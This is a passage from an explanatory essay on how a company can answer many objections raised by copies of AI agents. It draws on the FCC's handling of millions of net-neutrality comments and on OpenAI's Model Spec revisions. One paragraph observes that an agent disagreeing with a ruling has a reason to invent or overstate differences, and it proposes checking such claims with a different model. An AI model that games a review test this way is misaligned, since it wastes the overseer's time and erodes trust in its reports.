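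A ruling can be right about the objections that prompted it and still be too broad. A manager tired of warranty questions might write, "Delete everything over seven years old, because customers can keep their own receipts." That ruling would seem to cover the contracts agent's forty files, even though receipts have nothing to do with the lawsuit. Unlike a bad summary, which loses objections that agents have already sent, an overly broad ruling can stop them from sending new ones.

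Other rulings stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. If the company buys back all its ten-year warranties, agents that follow the old ruling will keep personal data that nobody needs, perhaps in breach of privacy law. A review date limits this, but at 20 minutes each, reviewing 100 rulings twice a year would take about 67 hours, or nearly 17 of the manager's four-hour days. Tying each ruling to the facts behind it would take less time, because the warranty ruling, for example, would lapse when the last warranty ends.

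### When to reopen a ruling

If any difference between two cases were enough to reopen a ruling, every case would return to the queue, because no two files are identical. A more useful test is whether the agent can name a fact that

- someone can check;
- the record of the ruling doesn't mention; and
- undermines one of the ruling's grounds, or adds a harm that the manager didn't weigh.

Under the warranty ruling, this would give:

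| What an agent finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Another purchase record under warranty | Follows the ruling |
| A more persuasive argument for keeping whole records | Saves it for the review |
| A purchase record that a lawyer has marked as evidence | Sends it to the manager |
| New terms that require a serial number for every claim | Sends them to the manager |

The evidence adds a new harm, but it affects only one record, which can wait while the other agents carry on. The new terms contradict the claim that nobody uses the rest of the record. That affects every warranty case, so the agents should stop deleting serial numbers until she replies.

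Suppose 60 more warranty cases arrive each day and two of them really differ. If agents send the manager those two and wrongly send 5% of the rest, she gets about five cases, which take half an hour instead of six hours. If they wrongly send half of the rest, she gets 31 and loses about half of the time saved. An agent that disagrees with a ruling has a reason to look for differences, so a different model could check whether the fact it cites is real and missing from the record. The company should also track how reopened cases end. If the manager rejects nearly all of them, the agents are probably applying the test too loosely. If she accepts many, she should rewrite the ruling.

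Some sound challenges to a ruling contain no new fact, for instance when the manager has misunderstood the law. The company could let its agents submit one joint argument a month against each ruling. It should also show the manager a few randomly chosen cases that agents settled under the ruling, because agents can't report a difference they haven't noticed.

### How US agencies answer millions of comments

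Federal agencies in the United States already answer many objections at once. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency that proposes a rule to invite public comments, consider them, and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, explains that courts also expect a response to any comment that raises a significant issue. The agency doesn't have to reply to each comment, so it can answer a point once even if a million people have made it.

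In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. Reading them at six minutes each would have taken about 1,100 people a year.

Most of them were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that the state's investigators counted nearly 18 million fake comments. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of them, about 50 cents each. The companies it hired copied names and addresses they already held and said these people had agreed to take part. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and another 1.6 million came from a source the investigators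 couldn't identify.

The FCC voted for the repeal that December. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, defended the process in letters to senators (FCC, 2018), writing that the agency doesn't decide by "merely tallying the comments". He said it had neither relied on nor cited comments that only stated support or opposition, and that its nearly 200-page order answered the significant issues. If an agency weighs reasons instead of counting senders, millions of fake signatures should make little difference. But according to its internal documents, the industry campaign wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover", so its organisers evidently thought numbers would help.

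A focus on detailed arguments also favours people who can afford lawyers. Mignon Clyburn, a commissioner who voted against the repeal, objected that the order cited "not even one consumer comment", according to Vice. Some customers might have known how a slow connection affected a clinic or a fire station, even if they had little to add to the legal analysis.

The FCC failed to answer commenters who warned that if providers could slow traffic or charge for speed, firefighters and other emergency workers might be unable to communicate in a crisis. According to the FCC's *Restoring Internet Freedom; Bridging the Digital Divide for Low-Income Consumers* (2021), the agency argued in court that this concern was "redundant" of objections from edge providers, the companies that run websites and other online services. The court disagreed because, unlike most harm to a website, harm from blocked communications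 during an emergency can't be put right later. An intermediary that merged the lawsuit with the warranty claims would make the same mistake.

The court upheld most of the repeal and returned only three issues to the FCC: public safety, access to utility poles, and a subsidy for low-income customers. It left the repeal in force in the meantime. In a later case about a band of radio frequencies, the D.C. Circuit (2021) rejected every challenge except one from broadcasters, who had asked the FCC to reserve a small part of the band. The court asked the agency to explain its answer to that request. A company could likewise reconsider an unanswered point without reopening the rest of a ruling.

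The FCC reconsidered the three issues and kept its decision in October 2020, nearly three years after the original vote. It found little risk to public safety and added that the benefits of the repeal would outweigh any harm. The FCC may have been right, but an agency that has defended a decision for years is unlikely to be the most impartial judge of it. A company might ask someone who didn't write the original ruling to decide reopened cases.

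### What carries over to AI objectors

The Administrative Conference's advice on mass comments is mostly about saving reading time without losing information. The Conference recommends software that groups identical or nearly identical comments and picks out their unique content. Agencies may also invite organisers to submit one comment with many signatures. When comments are identical, agencies may post a single example online, as long as the published total includes the duplicates. A company could likewise have 60 agents sign one objection and attach the facts each has found. The manager would read the argument once and still see that it applies to 60 archives.

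Grouping works less well when copies don't look alike. The Technology Policy Institute found that form letters to the FCC became more sophisticated and harder to identify between 2014 and 2017. Agents can word the same point in sixty ways without meaning to hide anything, so the software has to compare reasons instead of wording.

The Administrative Conference of the United States also advises agencies to flag computer-generated comments or store them separately, and to consider testing whether commenters are human. This advice doesn't help when every objector is an AI. Fake names should be less of a problem, because the company runs the agents and can record which instance sent each message, as long as the agents can't alter the record.

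The number of objections is also evidence of something different when they come from copies of one model. If a million real people oppose a rule, that is evidence about what the public wants, even if they all sign the same letter, though the conference deliberately takes no position on how much weight agencies should give such numbers. When a thousand copies of a model object, the manager mostly learns how that model reacts to a certain kind of instruction.

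Agencies also collect comments before a rule takes effect, while AI agents often object halfway through a job. A company could copy the agencies by showing a major order to all its agents a day early and ruling on the common objections before work begins.

The biggest difference is that people can take an agency to court. Judges ordered the FCC to return to public safety, but an agent can't go to court when a manager ignores its point. Unless someone else in the company can require her to answer, whether she fulfills the duty to respond to significant objections depends on her goodwill.

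### OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of rulings

AI developers also make general decisions that apply to every copy of a model. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the document to a constitution with case law, in which "explicit rulings" settle cases the general principles didn't foresee. It argues that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, so specific rules make its behaviour more predictable by "compressing many judgment calls into guidance". OpenAI revises the rules when users or staff find gaps and ambiguities, and it uses test scenarios to check whether models interpret the rules as intended. A company that issues its own rulings could test them the same way.

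The Spec also limits how far a mistake can spread. Users and developers can't override its hard rules, but most of its other rules are defaults that they can change. If a default doesn't suit a company, the company can replace it for its own agents without asking OpenAI to reconsider it.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of its detailed style rules and added guidance on using earlier conversations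 and memories to work out what people want.

Knowing a company's aims and commitments could prevent some of an agent's objections. An agent that reads "delete all records more than seven years old" literally may object whenever the order seems to conflict with something else. If it knows from earlier conversations that the company wants to save storage and always honours its warranties, it can exclude the warranty records from the deletion without asking.

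The revision could also create objections. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and describes a new section under which GPT should support human oversight and flag decisions it disagrees with. The model should also check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. It may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as their decision. An agent that considers what its principal might regret will probably find more to ask about than one that just carries out orders.

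OpenAI has published no figures on how the revision affects the number of objections. If better judgement prevented half of the archive agents' 160 daily objections, the manager would have 80 fewer to handle. But if the agents also checked with someone on another 1% of their 8,000 daily decisions, that would add 80 back, and the manager's load would not change.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer. Such examples work poorly as rulings, because a capable model would get them right anyway. People save the most time by deciding the hard cases, where agents would otherwise object or disagree with one another. OpenAI seemed to agree in March, when it wrote that its examples are often hard prompts near an important decision boundary. Mowshowitz nevertheless considers the new Spec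 similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the number of objections may change little.

Any effect may also take time to appear, since OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. This resembles a call for comments on a proposed rule, but the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to private companies, so it doesn't require OpenAI to answer significant comments.

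When agents rely more on judgement, those with different memories or files may also treat similar cases differently. One might keep a whole purchase record because a customer once complained, while another might delete everything except the date. If the manager wants consistency, she can still give them all her warranty ruling, because OpenAI lets developers and users direct the model within the boundaries it sets.
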